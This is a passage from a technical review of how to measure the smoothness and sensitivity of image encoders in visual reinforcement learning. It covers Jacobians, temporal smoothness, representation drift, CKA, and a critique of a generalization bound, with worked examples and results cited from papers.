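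Spectral normalisation did poorly because its bound is loose. With a limit of 20, the largest ratio found was only 6.05, and the policy lost on clean images with a score of −18.7. The method ruled out many networks that would have stayed within the limit and played well.

The table also shows that Lipschitz constants can be misleading for ranking agents. At a limit of 100, spectral normalisation and Sandwich layers had almost the same measured ratio, yet the Sandwich policy withstood worst-case perturbations twice as long. The spectrally normalised policy with a limit of 60 was easier to beat than the CNN, whose measured ratio was 30 times as high. The normalised policy barely won on clean images, so a slight loss of skill was enough to make it lose.

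Too much smoothness can also prevent good control. Barbara and colleagues trained policies to swing up a pendulum using its angle and speed as inputs, a task where the best policy reverses the torque abruptly. A limit of 4 barely reduced performance on the clean task and made the policy steadier under delays, but a limit of 3 harmed performance.

### Estimating which pixels matter to the policy

A local estimate can also show where in the image an agent is sensitive. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Touch What Matters*, used this to choose which pixels to alter during training. Their method, TLDA, blurs the image x around pixel (i, j) to produce xᵢⱼ, and then calculates

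Kᵢⱼ = D(π(· | xᵢⱼ), π(· | x)) / d(xᵢⱼ, x)

K is the distance between the policy's action distributions for the two images, divided by the distance between the images. TLDA keeps the original pixels where K is at least its average over the image and strongly alters the rest, for example by blending in a photograph. Because K measures changes in the policy's output, it can be 0 even where the latent moves a long way in a direction that the policy ignores.

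Yuan and colleagues' implementation departs from the formula by calculating K at every fifth pixel, using the Euclidean distance between actions and treating the denominator as constant. Because the denominator is constant, K partly measures how much detail there is to blur. Blurring a plain grey wall barely changes the image, so the wall gets a K near 0 even if the policy would respond strongly to a red wall.

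They justify the method with a bound on how far an alteration can change the value function:

|Q(x, a) − Q(x̃, a)| ≤ 2r_max (K_π · d_max + 1) / (1 − γ)

Here r_max is the largest possible absolute value of a reward, K_π is the policy's Lipschitz constant and d_max is the largest distance between an image and its altered version. The bound is too loose to be informative. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, values lie between −100 and 100, so no two values can differ by more than 200, but the right-hand side is at least 200 even when K_π is 0.

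The experimental results provide better support. On five simulated control tasks with changed colours or video backgrounds, TLDA had the best return in seven of ten cases. For the running cheetah with video backgrounds, its return was 356, compared with 102 for DrQ and 292 for SVEA, which alters images strongly without protecting any pixels. SVEA was better at swinging up a pole, with a return of 782 compared with TLDA's 671. In simulated driving on a wet road at noon, TLDA drove 100 metres in 18 per cent of trials, compared with 8.8 per cent for SVEA and 0.8 per cent for DrQ.

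Yuan and colleagues also tried protecting randomly chosen patches, which slowed learning in some tasks, so the choice of pixels seems to matter. Maps of K on new backgrounds showed high values on the robot's body for TLDA and on the background for SVEA. But TLDA computes K from the policy it is training, so it would protect the background if that policy wrongly relied on it.

### Why encoders trained without augmentation become sensitive

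Cetin, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels*, used the Jacobian to investigate why random shifts help agents learn. In these simulated tasks the camera stays fixed relative to the robot, so the agent never needs to ignore the position of the picture, even though teaching the encoder to do so is the obvious explanation for why shifts help.

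They trained DrQ-v2, a later version of DrQ, to make the cheetah run, and switched off the shifts after 500,000 steps. Returns then rose slightly, whereas agents trained without shifts from the start failed to make consistent progress. When they switched the shifts off earlier, after 200,000 steps, returns nearly matched those of agents that kept them. The same happened with a four-legged walker after 500,000 steps. An encoder and policy trained to copy an expert's actions also matched the expert without any shifts. Shifts therefore seem to matter mostly early in reinforcement learning. None of these tests moved the camera, so they don't measure whether the encoders stayed stable under shifts after augmentation stopped.

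To isolate the problem, Cetin and colleagues recorded 15,000 steps of a cheetah acting at random. They trained an encoder and a value function on this fixed data, then trained a policy to choose the actions with the highest predicted values. They varied the use of shifts only while the value function was learning.

| Input and training of the value function | Return |
|---|---|
| Images with random shifts | 86.5 |
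| Images without shifts | 9.2 |
| True joint positions and speeds | 79.1 |
| No shifts, encoder fixed at random weights | 43.6 |
| No shifts, encoder fixed at weights learned with shifts | 77.6 |
| No shifts, rewards normalised | 38.6 |
| No shifts, targets that include ten steps of reward | 36.5 |

The best episode in the recorded data had a return of only 10.8, so the agent trained with shifts improved greatly on its data, while the agent trained without them did not. Even an untrained encoder with random weights did better than one trained without shifts, so the problem came from how the encoder learned rather than from the use of images as input.

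The value function trains on targets that include its own predictions, which start out random. When rewards are small and rare, as in data from a cheetah that hardly moves, those predictions make up most of the target. A flexible convolutional encoder can fit them by picking up fine detail in each image. Cetin and colleagues call this "catastrophic self-overfitting". The agent without shifts had a lower training error than the agent with them (0.0021 against 0.021), but its predicted values correlated less with the actual returns.

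They then computed the Jacobians of both encoders on 128 stacks of images from the recorded data, using four random seeds. The Frobenius norm was on average 2.85 times as large without shifts, so that encoder was more sensitive to small changes in pixels. The value function was less sensitive to the agent's actions without shifts, and its predictions had about a third as much variance when the action changed.

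The figure of 2.85 may overstate the difference, because the printed formula for the Frobenius norm sums the squared entries but omits the square root. If the code did the same, 2.85 is a ratio of squared norms, and the typical response to noise was only √2.85, or about 1.7, times as large. The ratio also measures changes in the convolutional feature maps, not in the short latent that the policy receives, and it doesn't correct for the overall size of the features.

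### Whether low sensitivity is a cause or a by-product

Cetin and colleagues think low sensitivity to noise is a by-product of smooth features, not the reason shifts succeed. The feature maps of the encoder trained with shifts varied smoothly across the image, while those of the other encoder jumped abruptly between neighbouring positions. The gradients, which determine how the encoder's weights change, showed the same difference. The researchers suggest that shifts send the gradient for one position through slightly different parts of the image each time, so abrupt differences average out and the features become smooth.

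To separate the two, they trained agents without shifts but with spectral normalisation on the last convolutional layer. This limits how much that layer can magnify a change, but doesn't require neighbouring features to be similar. Returns improved in some cases but stayed below those of agents trained with shifts. They concluded that low sensitivity is a by-product of stable features rather than what defines them.

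Their method, A-LIX, smooths the gradients directly by randomly mixing each feature with its neighbours on the map. It adjusts how far the mixing reaches according to how abruptly the gradients vary. Without image augmentation, A-LIX averaged 720 on 12 tasks of medium difficulty, compared with 671 for DrQ-v2. On three hard tasks with a simulated human, it averaged 592, compared with 478 for DrQ-v2. These results support the idea that smoothing the gradients helps, but lower sensitivity may also contribute, since mixing could reduce sensitivity too.

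The spectral normalisation test is also too weak to establish the by-product account, although that account is plausible. The test constrained only one layer, so the earlier layers could still magnify small changes. Cetin and colleagues report these agents' returns but not their Jacobians, so it is unclear whether the encoders became as insensitive as those trained with shifts.

*Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models* (Fang, Du and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence. It added a penalty on the Jacobian norm to an agent that learns to predict future latents, but applied the penalty to the predictive model rather than the encoder. Returns on clean images were nearly identical for a walker, at 967.1 with the penalty and 966.5 without it. The penalty raised the return from 333 to 619 under the strongest noise over the whole image, and from 447 to 685 with noise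 over three quarters of the image. When the image was rotated by 30 degrees, the return rose only from 198 to 226.

Fang and colleagues also added artificial errors to the latents during training. After 600,000 steps, the walker scored 966 with the penalty and 43 without it. Directly reducing sensitivity can therefore protect both learning and later performance, at least in this part of the agent. This is evidence that sensitivity is more than a side effect, but it doesn't show that the encoder's sensitivity causes the early failures Cetin and colleagues studied.

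Low sensitivity alone does not make an encoder good. An and colleagues trained four versions of a model that plans its movements through two rooms, one of them without the loss that keeps latents spread out. That version's latents collapsed. It responded least to image noise, but it succeeded in only 33 per cent of trials on clean images, compared with at least 96 per cent for the others.

A more direct test would penalise the encoder's Jacobian, relative to the spread of its latents, until it matched that of an encoder trained with shifts. If the returns still fell short while the features remained abrupt, this would strongly support the explanation that sensitivity is a by-product. If the returns caught up, sensitivity would be a more plausible cause.

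## Measuring smoothness over time

The Jacobian describes how the latent responds to edits of a single image. Latents also change from frame to frame as the robot moves, and during training the latent of a fixed image changes as the encoder's weights change. Papers use words such as "smooth" and "consistent" for stability across frames and for stability across training, but the two are independent. A frozen encoder's latents can jump between frames, and an encoder whose latents change gradually along every trajectory can still give the same image very different latents at two checkpoints.

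### Movement between consecutive observations

For a recorded trajectory of T observations, the simplest measure of temporal smoothness is the average distance between neighbouring latents:

M = (1/(T − 1)) Σₜ ‖φ(xₜ₊₁) − φ(xₜ)‖

McInroe and colleagues computed this distance on the ten walker episodes from their perturbation test. They expected good latents to change gradually because joint angles do, and KSL's latents did change more slowly and steadily than those of the other methods. They plot the result without giving values, so the size of the advantage is unclear. KSL's training probably contributes directly, since it involves predicting latents several steps ahead, which is easier when they change little between steps.

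Every encoder in the test received the same images, so the robot's motion can't explain the ranking. But the ranking could reflect differences in the scale of the latents, since raw distances depend on scale. Some of the smoothness also comes from the input. Each observation stacks three frames, so neighbouring observations share two, although at different positions in the stack.

### Dividing by the movement of the true state

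M is harder to compare across tasks or policies. Suppose a latent changes by 0.5 for every radian a joint turns, the joint turns at 2 radians per second, and each simulator step lasts 0.01 seconds. The action repeat is the number of simulator steps for which the agent holds each action.

| Recording | Joint movement per observation | Latent movement | Latent movement divided by joint movement |
|---|---|---|---|
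| Action repeat of 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Action repeat of 8 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Action repeat of 2, robot half as fast | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Action repeat of 2, latents multiplied by ten | 0.04 | 0.2 | 5 |

These differences occur in practice. McInroe and colleagues use an action repeat of 2 for the walker and 8 for the pole on a cart. They also mention another method, PI-SAC, whose developers used 4 for the pole. Speed matters most when each agent supplies its own test images. An agent lying on the floor has smoother latents than one that runs, so M would give the failed agent a better score.

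Haninger, Vicente Garcia and Krüger (2020), in *Towards Learning Controllable Representations of Physical Systems*, removed the effect of motion by dividing the latent's movement by that of the true state:

ρ = E[‖zₜ₊₁ − zₜ‖ / ‖sₜ₊₁ − sₜ‖]

Their simulated robot inserts a peg into a hole whose position varies, using a wrist camera and a force sensor. They trained several autoencoders, some with a penalty on the distance between consecutive latents, and computed the ratio for each on the same trajectories. The penalty lowered the average ratio, meaning that latents from the penalized autoencoders changed less for a given robot movement.

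The ratio still depends on the scale of the latents, as the last row of the table shows. Haninger and colleagues also warn that shrinking the latents can make them look smoother. To correct for scale, one can divide the latent movement by the typical distance between randomly chosen latents, and the state movement by the typical distance between randomly chosen states. If neighbouring latents are 0.1 apart and random latents are typically 2.0 apart, the corrected latent movement is 0.05. If the state moves by 0.02 and random states are typically 0.8 apart, the corrected state movement is 0.025. The corrected ratio is then 2, and multiplying every latent by ten doesn't change it.

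The true state mixes positions with speeds, and recording positions in millimetres instead of metres would make them dominate the denominator. Dividing each state variable by its standard deviation prevents this. When the robot stands still, the denominator is 0 and the ratio is undefined. Dividing the average latent movement by the average state movement is safer, as is reporting the still moments separately, because any latent movement then must come from something other than the robot.

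### Why slower latents are not always better

Haninger and colleagues also give an argument for when smoothness is worth having. If the latent and the state have the same number of variables, k, and G is the matrix of derivatives of the latent with respect to the state, then

H(z) − E[ln |det G|] ≤ H(s)

The differential entropy H measures how widely values are spread. The two sides are equal only if each latent corresponds to exactly one state. A good encoder should therefore have widely spread latents that still change slowly as the state changes. Multiplying all latents by ten adds k ln 10 to both terms on the left, so rescaling the latents has no benefit.

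Their results only partly fit this. They trained two reinforcement learning algorithms on each encoder's latents, with ten random seeds each. Encoders with a higher estimate of the left-hand side tended to give better performance, but performance was more strongly related to two direct tests of whether the latent identifies the state: the mutual information between latent and state, and the error of a network that predicts the state from the latent.

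They also measured the distance between latents that were many steps apart. The encoders that led to better control had latents that moved apart faster. These encoders had trained with a weaker version of the penalty that variational autoencoders use to limit how much information the latent carries. The smoothness penalty also improved control mainly for these encoders. This is a slight problem for the argument, which assumes that something keeps the spread of the latents fixed, because a weaker penalty does this less firmly. All this evidence comes from one simulated task.

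A latent should sometimes jump from one step to the next. While the robot slides the peg across the surface to find the hole, it should move sideways. When the peg drops over the edge, its position may change by only a millimetre, but the robot should now push down. Suppose the latent moves by 0.05 on 99 steps and by 2 on the step where the peg drops. That step accounts for 29 per cent of the total distance but 94 per cent of the total squared distance. A training penalty on squared distance would therefore fall mostly on the one jump that helps the policy. Reporting the steps around contacts separately keeps a useful jump from being counted as a fault.

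The opposite error occurs when the scenery changes slowly. An encoder that records only the colour of a slowly fading wall has a low ratio ρ. Two extra renderings of the same trajectory would reveal this error, one with the robot moving in front of a fixed wall and one with the wall fading behind a motionless robot. A good encoder's latents would change only in the first rendering, while the wall-colour encoder's would change only in the second.

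### The curvature of the latent path

The distance between neighbouring latents doesn't depend on the direction of movement. The sequences (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 0) both move by 1 at each step, but the first continues in a straight line and the second turns back. Curvature measures capture this difference. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, use the cosine similarity between successive movements:

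Cₜ = (vₜ · vₜ₊₁) / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₊₁‖), where vₜ = zₜ₊₁ − zₜ

C is 1 for the straight sequence, 0 for a right-angled turn, and −1 for the sequence that turns back. Multiplying all latents by ten doesn't change C. If the latent has many dimensions and is only independent noise around a fixed point, C is about −0.5, because a random move away from that point tends to be followed by a move back.

A constant encoder has no direction of movement, so C is undefined. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) leaves out any pair in which either movement is shorter than 0.000001. That avoids dividing by 0, but when a noisy camera films a motionless robot, the noise would usually move the latent further than this threshold and contribute random directions. Reporting the share of excluded pairs would also help, because a nearly collapsed encoder could get a good score from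 the few pairs that remain. The fading wall is still a problem, because a latent that records a steady fade follows a straight line.

Wang and colleagues tested curvature in agents that plan. Their encoder turns camera images into latents, a second network predicts how actions change the latents, and a planner adjusts the actions by gradient descent until the predicted latent is close to that of a goal image. Training the encoder to make latents predictable generally straightened the latents' paths, even without a curvature penalty. Adding the penalty 1 − C straightened them further.

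The table gives success rates when the planner chose all its actions in advance. The encoder here was a frozen DINOv2 network with a small trainable network on top.

| Task | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Two rooms joined by a door | 80.0% | 90.7% |
| U-shaped maze | 44.0% | 94.0% |
| Larger maze | 72.0% | 82.7% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 70.0% | 77.3% |

The penalty did not always improve success. With an encoder trained from scratch on the block-pushing task, success was 71.3 per cent without the penalty and 70.7 per cent with it. When the planner could revise its plan along the way, the figures were 70.7 per cent without the penalty and 91.3 per cent with it. The encoders also differed in learning rate. Wang and colleagues trained those without the penalty at a tenth of the usual rate because they did badly at the full rate.

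Their theory gives a reason to expect a benefit. Suppose the latent follows the rule z′ = Az + Ba, and A differs from the identity matrix by at most ε. Over K steps, the condition number of the planning problem, which governs how slowly gradient descent converges, is at most

κ(B)² · ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε))²⁽ᴷ⁻¹⁾

where κ(B) is the condition number of B. With κ(B) = 1 and five steps, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.3 raises this bound from about 5 to about 140. Real encoders and predictors aren't linear, so this explains the effect without guaranteeing it.

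On the block-pushing task, Wang and colleagues also tried a plain penalty on the squared distance between neighbouring latents. It brought no improvement, and larger weights generally reduced success. A policy that reads the latent directly may benefit less from straight paths than a planner that measures distances to a goal, so these results are weak evidence about agents such as SAC or DrQ.

In another maze from Wang and colleagues, touching the right wall teleports the agent to the left side. The two places look different and are far apart, but a single step connects them. In the example they show, the agent with straightened latents planned a route through the teleport. For a task like this, the number of steps between states is a better measure than the distance between positions.

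### Changes in sensitivity between checkpoints

The other kind of smoothness concerns the encoder's own changes during training. McInroe and colleagues want these changes to be gradual, because the policy has to learn from latents that the encoder keeps altering. For each type of perturbation, they took the absolute difference in sensitivity between one checkpoint and the next, 5,000 training steps later:

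| Method | Translation | Erasing | "Flipping" |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSL | 0.008 | 0.0004 | 0.001 |
| CURL | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| SAC-AE | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| DrQ | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| RAD | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| SAC from pixels | 0.032 | 0.088 | 0.452 |

KSL has the lowest values except for translation, where CURL does better. The "Flipping" column may really hold the results for Gaussian noise.

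The values for SAC from pixels are large partly because its sensitivity is high. The measure uses absolute changes, so a rise from 1.00 to 1.05 counts five times as much as a rise from 0.10 to 0.11, although the first is a 5 per cent change and the second is 10 per cent. Dividing each change by the average sensitivity of the two checkpoints would separate instability from high sensitivity.

A more serious problem is that the latents can change completely while the sensitivity stays the same. Suppose a clean image has the latent (0.5, −0.2), a noisy version has (0.5, 0.1), and the policy sets a torque to the sum of the two numbers. By the next checkpoint, every latent has rotated 90 degrees about the origin, so the clean image has (0.2, 0.5) and the noisy one has (−0.1, 0.5). The two latents are 0.3 apart at both checkpoints, so the measured change in sensitivity is 0. But if the policy hasn't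 changed, its torque for the clean image has risen from 0.3 to 0.7.

### Representation drift on fixed images

Representation drift measures this movement directly. One encodes the same n images with the encoders φ₁ and φ₂ from two checkpoints and averages the distances:

D = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ₂(xᵢ) − φ₁(xᵢ)‖

McInroe and colleagues could have computed D without collecting new data, since they encoded the same ten episodes at all 20 checkpoints. Like other raw distances, D should be reported with the typical distance between the latents of different images.

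Some drift is normal in reinforcement learning. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) attributes it to continual changes in the training data, which depend on the agent's behaviour, and in the learning targets, which depend on the agent's predictions.

Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2025), in *Imagine Beyond!*, tracked D in agents that learn from images to reach goals in mazes. The encoder trains on places the agent has visited, and the agent picks its goals from the encoder's latent space. The researchers drew test images evenly from the whole maze, including places the agent might never have reached, and compared encoders 40,000 training steps apart. They used four mazes, with six random seeds each and 4 million steps of training.

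Castanet and colleagues compared three methods. Their own, DRAG, gives extra weight to places that the encoder represents poorly. Its latents drifted more than those of an older method, RIG, and the amount of drift varied less between seeds. RIG's drift fell almost to 0 after a while because its encoder had nothing new to learn. In the maze that the paper illustrates, the RIG agent never got past the first U-turn. DRAG reached about 80 per cent of test goals on average, while the best improved version of RIG stayed below 60 per cent. The third method, SKEW-FIT, often escaped the dead end, but its drift and performance both varied a lot between seeds. Low drift can therefore mean either that the encoder has settled on a good representation or that learning has stalled, and one needs the agent's performance to tell which.

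D also depends on the interval between checkpoints. If the latents move steadily in one direction, D will be eight times as large over 40,000 steps as over 5,000, but if they move randomly, it will be only about 2.8 times as large. Comparing D over several intervals shows which description is closer.

A large D for the current encoder doesn't always mean that the policy's inputs have changed as much. Castanet and colleagues give their agent latents from a delayed copy of the encoder, whose weights gradually follow those of the current encoder. This spreads the drift over more updates, though the copy eventually moves just as far. In such an agent, D should be measured on the copy, because the policy receives the copy's latents.

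*RAIL* (2026), an imitation learning method, allows the latents to drift but penalises the effect on the policy. During each round of encoder updates, it compares the policy's outputs for the same observations under the current encoder and a copy frozen at the start of the round. The encoder can then change freely in directions that don't affect the policy's outputs.

### Comparing checkpoints up to rotation

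If a new policy will train on the latents, a rotation of the whole latent space hardly matters, since the policy can learn to read the rotated numbers. What matters is whether the latents keep their positions relative to each other. The Procrustes distance tests this by finding the best match between the two sets before measuring how far apart they are:

P = min over Q of √(Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − Qbᵢ‖²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the latents of image i at the two checkpoints, after subtracting each checkpoint's average latent, and Q is any rotation or reflection.

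Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pattern of similarities between images. *VLA-Trace* (2026) uses its linear form to compare robot policies at different stages of training:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

X contains the latents from one checkpoint and Y those from the other, with one row per image. CKA ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means the pattern is the same. "Centred" refers to subtracting the average latent, which *RL's Razor* (2025), a study of language models, writes out as a separate step. Without this subtraction, two sets of latents that both lie far from the origin would look similar however they were arranged.

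A small example with three images shows how the measures differ. In one case, all the latents rotate by 90 degrees, and in the other, the second number in each image's latent becomes 0.

| | First checkpoint | After a quarter turn | After losing the second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Image B | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| Image C | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 0) |
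| Drift D | | 2.28 | 0.67 |
| Procrustes distance P | | 0 | 1.41 |
| Linear CKA | | 1 | 0.95 |

Drift is larger for the quarter turn, which keeps all the information, than for the change that gives images B and C the same latent. The Procrustes distance reverses the order. CKA also ranks the quarter turn as the smaller change, but it still gives the other change a high score of 0.95, even though two of the three images now have the same latent. The score is high because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the latents vary most, and here the first number varies more than the second. A high CKA is therefore weak evidence that small but important differences have survived.

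In trained networks, too, the raw latents can change much more than their relative positions. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) followed image networks that learned a series of tasks without reinforcement learning. In their later layers, CKA between neighbouring checkpoints was 0.87 to 0.97, and it was still about 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 further tasks. The correlation between an image's old and new activations fell much more over the same gaps. In the earliest layers, even neighbouring checkpoints had a CKA of only about 0.64.

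CKA requires row i of both matrices to come from the same image. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026), a study of agents that play video games with randomly generated levels, shows the effect of breaking this rule. CKA between an encoder's latents for training levels and its latents for different, unseen levels was well above chance. But it was the same between training levels and other training levels, as long as the paired images came from the same moment in their episodes. The values reflected time within the episode, not whether the levels were new.

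That study also gives the CKA value to expect by chance. Shuffling the rows of one matrix produces an average CKA of √(p_X p_Y)/(n − 1), where n is the number of images and p_X and p_Y are the effective numbers of dimensions over which the latents spread. For latents spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the chance value is 0.2 with 101 images and 0.02 with 1,001. On one game, the raw CKA values for two encoder designs differed by a factor of 3.44, but dividing each by its chance value reduced that factor to 1.14.

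Different checkpoints act differently and soon see different images, so comparing them on the same images requires choosing which checkpoint's images to use. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026), which follows pretrained robot policies as they learn a sequence of tasks, uses trajectories from the final checkpoint and compares the latents at every fifth action. As with other expert images, some may be unfamiliar to earlier checkpoints, so the comparison is worth repeating on images from an early checkpoint.

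## How a change in the latent reaches actions, predictions and reward

A perturbation that changes the latent lowers the agent's reward only if the new latent leads to a different action, and that action either earns less immediately or takes the robot to worse states. Most of the measures described so far cover the change in the latent but not its effect on actions and reward. In agents that plan, the latent first passes through a learned model that predicts the future, and the agent then uses those predictions to choose an action.

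### Why the direction of a shift matters

Suppose an agent balances a pole on a cart. Its latent has two numbers, and its policy sets the force on the cart to 2z₁ and ignores z₂. With a clean image, the force is 0.2, a gentle push to the right that keeps the pole upright. Three perturbations each move the latent by a distance of 0.4:

| Image | Latent | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.2 |
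| Shifted along z₂ | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.2 |
| Shifted at an angle | (−0.1, 0.85) | −0.2 |
| Shifted along z₁ | (−0.3, 0.5) | −0.6 |

Both shifts are the same size in Euclidean distance, but the one along z₂ is harmless, while the one along z₁ reverses the push and triples its strength, which could make the pole fall.

A small latent shift Δ changes the action by about J_πΔ, where J_π is the matrix of derivatives of the action with respect to the latent. If the latent has 50 numbers and the action is a single force, there are 49 perpendicular directions in which a small shift leaves the force almost unchanged. A shift in a random direction typically has only 1/√50, or 14 per cent, of its length along the one direction that changes the force. But an image change such as a red wall shifts the latent in a particular direction, which the policy may or may not respond to.

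A simple remedy is to measure the change in the action too, by averaging ‖π(φ(x̃)) − π(φ(x))‖ over the test images. For an agent such as SAC, which samples its actions from a distribution, one can compare the means of the two distributions. This measure doesn't depend on the scale of the latents, but a policy that ignores the image gets the best possible score, 0, so one still has to report the return on clean images alongside it.

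Equal changes in the action can also reduce the return by very different amounts. An error of 0.2 in the hip torque may hardly matter while the walker's foot is in the air, but could tip the walker over during a push-off. The critic can be used to estimate this loss roughly, by computing Q for the clean action and for the perturbed action, with the clean latent both times, and taking the difference. The estimate is only as good as the critic's estimates for actions that the agent rarely takes.

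### How small shifts can compound

A wrong action also changes the next state, and so the next image. The bound below is an illustration of how such errors can build up, not a published result. Imagine two copies of a simulator that start in the same state and use the same random numbers. One agent receives clean images and the other receives perturbed ones. Let dₜ be the distance between the two robots' states after t steps, and define five constants:

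- ϱ is the furthest that the perturbation moves the latent of any state.
- L_φ is the most that the clean latent can change per unit of change in the state.
- L_π is the most that the action can change per unit of change in the latent.
- L_s is the most that the next state can change per unit of change in the current state, for the same action.
- L_a is the most that the next state can change per unit of change in the action, for the same current state.

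The bound then takes three steps:

1. The two agents' latents differ by at most L_φdₜ because the states differ, plus ϱ because of the perturbation.
2. Their actions differ by at most L_π(L_φdₜ + ϱ).
3. Their next states differ by at most L_sdₜ + L_aL_π(L_φdₜ + ϱ).

Collecting the terms in dₜ gives

dₜ₊₁ ≤ κdₜ + L_aL_πϱ, where κ = L_s + L_aL_πL_φ

Since the robots start in the same state, repeating this t times gives

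dₜ ≤ L_aL_πϱ · (κᵗ − 1)/(κ − 1)

The last fraction is the accumulated factor, and it depends heavily on whether κ is above or below 1:

| κ | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | About 138,000 |

(The fraction is undefined at κ = 1, where its limit is t.) If the perturbation can add 0.01 to the difference at each step, the states stay within 0.1 of each other for κ = 0.9. For κ = 1.1, the bound after 100 steps is about 1,380, which is too loose to be informative for most robots.

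The robots can stay close together even when κ is above 1. Suppose s is the tilt of a pole, the next tilt is 1.05s + a, the clean latent equals s, and the policy is a = −0.25z. Then L_s is 1.05 and the other terms add 0.25, so κ is 1.3. But this policy pushes against the tilt, so any difference between the two poles shrinks to 1.05 − 0.25 = 0.8 of its size at each step. If the perturbation always adds ϱ to the latent, the difference settles at 1.25ϱ, while the bound after 100 steps is about 200 billion times ϱ. The bound is this loose because Lipschitz constants measure how strongly the policy responds but not in which direction, so a stabilising response raises κ as much as a destabilising one.

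### The theorem of Lyu and colleagues

Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, used constants of the same kind to bound the loss of return itself. Their agent trains on clean images and is then tested, with its weights fixed, while a distractor alters every image. They draw all of an episode's random numbers before it begins so that the clean and altered episodes can share them. They treat the image as the state, so their L_φ refers to changes in the image.

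The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The next state changes smoothly with the current state and the action, with constants L_s and L_a.
- The action changes smoothly with the latent, with constant L_π, and the latent changes smoothly with the image, with constant L_φ.
- The reward is bounded and changes by at most L_rs per unit of change in the state and L_ra per unit of change in the action.
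- The starting states of training and testing differ by at most ε, and the next states by at most ζ for the same state and action.
- The distractor moves no latent by more than ϱ.

With κ as before, λ = L_rs + L_raL_πL_φ, and episodes that run from step 0 to step T, the theorem states that the expected returns in testing and training differ by at most

λζ Σₜ γᵗ(κᵗ − 1)/(κ − 1) + λε Σₜ γᵗκᵗ + L_raL_πϱ(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ)

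The first term covers the change in physics, the second the change in starting state and the third the distractor. Another version of the theorem compares the test return with the average over n training episodes, which adds two terms that shrink as n grows. One of them is proportional to √(m/n), where m is the number of weights in the policy. With a million weights and 500 episodes, √(m/n) is about 45.

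The first two terms stay moderate in long episodes only if γκ is below 1. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 1.1, the sum in the second term exceeds 10¹⁹ after 500 steps, so even a tiny difference in the starting state makes the bound useless. The distractor term grows much more slowly. With L_raL_π = 0.5 and ϱ = 0.2, it is 9.9 over 500 steps, about a tenth of the highest possible return when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

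The third term behaves so well because its proof ignores how perturbed actions change the states the robot visits. Lyu and colleagues derive the term by comparing the clean and perturbed actions at the same sequence of states, so a perturbed action changes the reward but not where the robot goes. In a real episode it also changes where the robot goes, and a small example shows that the theorem then fails. Suppose a robot at position s moves to s + a and earns 1 − |s|, so it should stay at 0. Its policy is a = −0.5z, its clean latent equals s, and the distractor adds 0.2 to the latent. The robot drifts to −0.2 and stays there, earning 0.8 per step instead of 1. Despite this loss, the whole bound is 0, because the reward doesn't depend on the action (so L_ra is 0) and the physics and starting state are unchanged.

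The distractor term is therefore valid for scoring an agent's altered actions along a recorded path, but not for running the agent in the altered scene. The second case needs an extra term, λ Σₜ γᵗdₜ, with dₜ from the illustration above. This term brings back the factor κᵗ and its exponential growth.

### Experiments on altered backgrounds and colours

Lyu and colleagues tested their conclusions on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, in which agents train on clean images of the simulated robots and then face altered ones. They used three settings:

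- "Color-hard" changes the colours at random.
- "Video-easy" puts one of ten videos behind the robot.
- "Video-hard" draws on up to 100 videos, which are more complex and change faster, and removes the ground as well.

The researchers compared six algorithms: DrQ, CURL, SVEA, PAD, SODA and PIE-G. PAD keeps training its encoder during the test, SODA trains its encoder to produce similar latents for differently altered views of the same state, and PIE-G uses an encoder pretrained on ordinary photographs. Each algorithm trained for 500,000 steps with five random seeds. The researchers then recorded trajectories of 1,000 steps in the clean environment, changed only the colours or the background, and measured how far the latents and the actions moved, averaging over 100 episodes.

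In the walker-walking, finger-spinning and pole-swing-up tasks, DrQ's latents and actions generally changed the most. SODA, SVEA and PIE-G, which perform better in new scenery, mostly showed small changes. CURL and PAD tended to fall in between, though in a few cases they changed more than DrQ. These gaps are hard to quantify because most of the values appear only in plots.

The task of keeping the walker standing was an exception. In the color-hard and video-hard settings, DrQ's latents moved less than those of SVEA and PIE-G, but its actions moved more. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to a policy that is more sensitive to changes in its latent. For 10,000 random pairs of walking images with video backgrounds, they divided the squared distance between the actions by the squared distance between the latents. The largest ratio was 24 for DrQ and 7.8 for PIE-G, or about 4.9 and 2.8 after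 taking square roots. They recommend measuring how far the actions move rather than the latents, partly because PIE-G's encoder was trained differently and its latents are on a different scale.

That recommendation fits the direction example. The video-easy version of the standing task also supports it, since DrQ moved less than SVEA by both measures and had the higher return, 873 against 795. But the color-hard version is a counterexample. DrQ's actions moved more than those of SVEA and PIE-G, yet Lyu and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to theirs. This may be because standing still doesn't require precise actions.

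They also present the ratios as evidence that the policy satisfies the smoothness assumption, because a line of finite slope lies above all the points. But any finite set of pairs with different latents has a largest ratio, so such a line would exist for any policy. The largest ratio does give a lower bound on L_π.

### What an upper bound can show about causes

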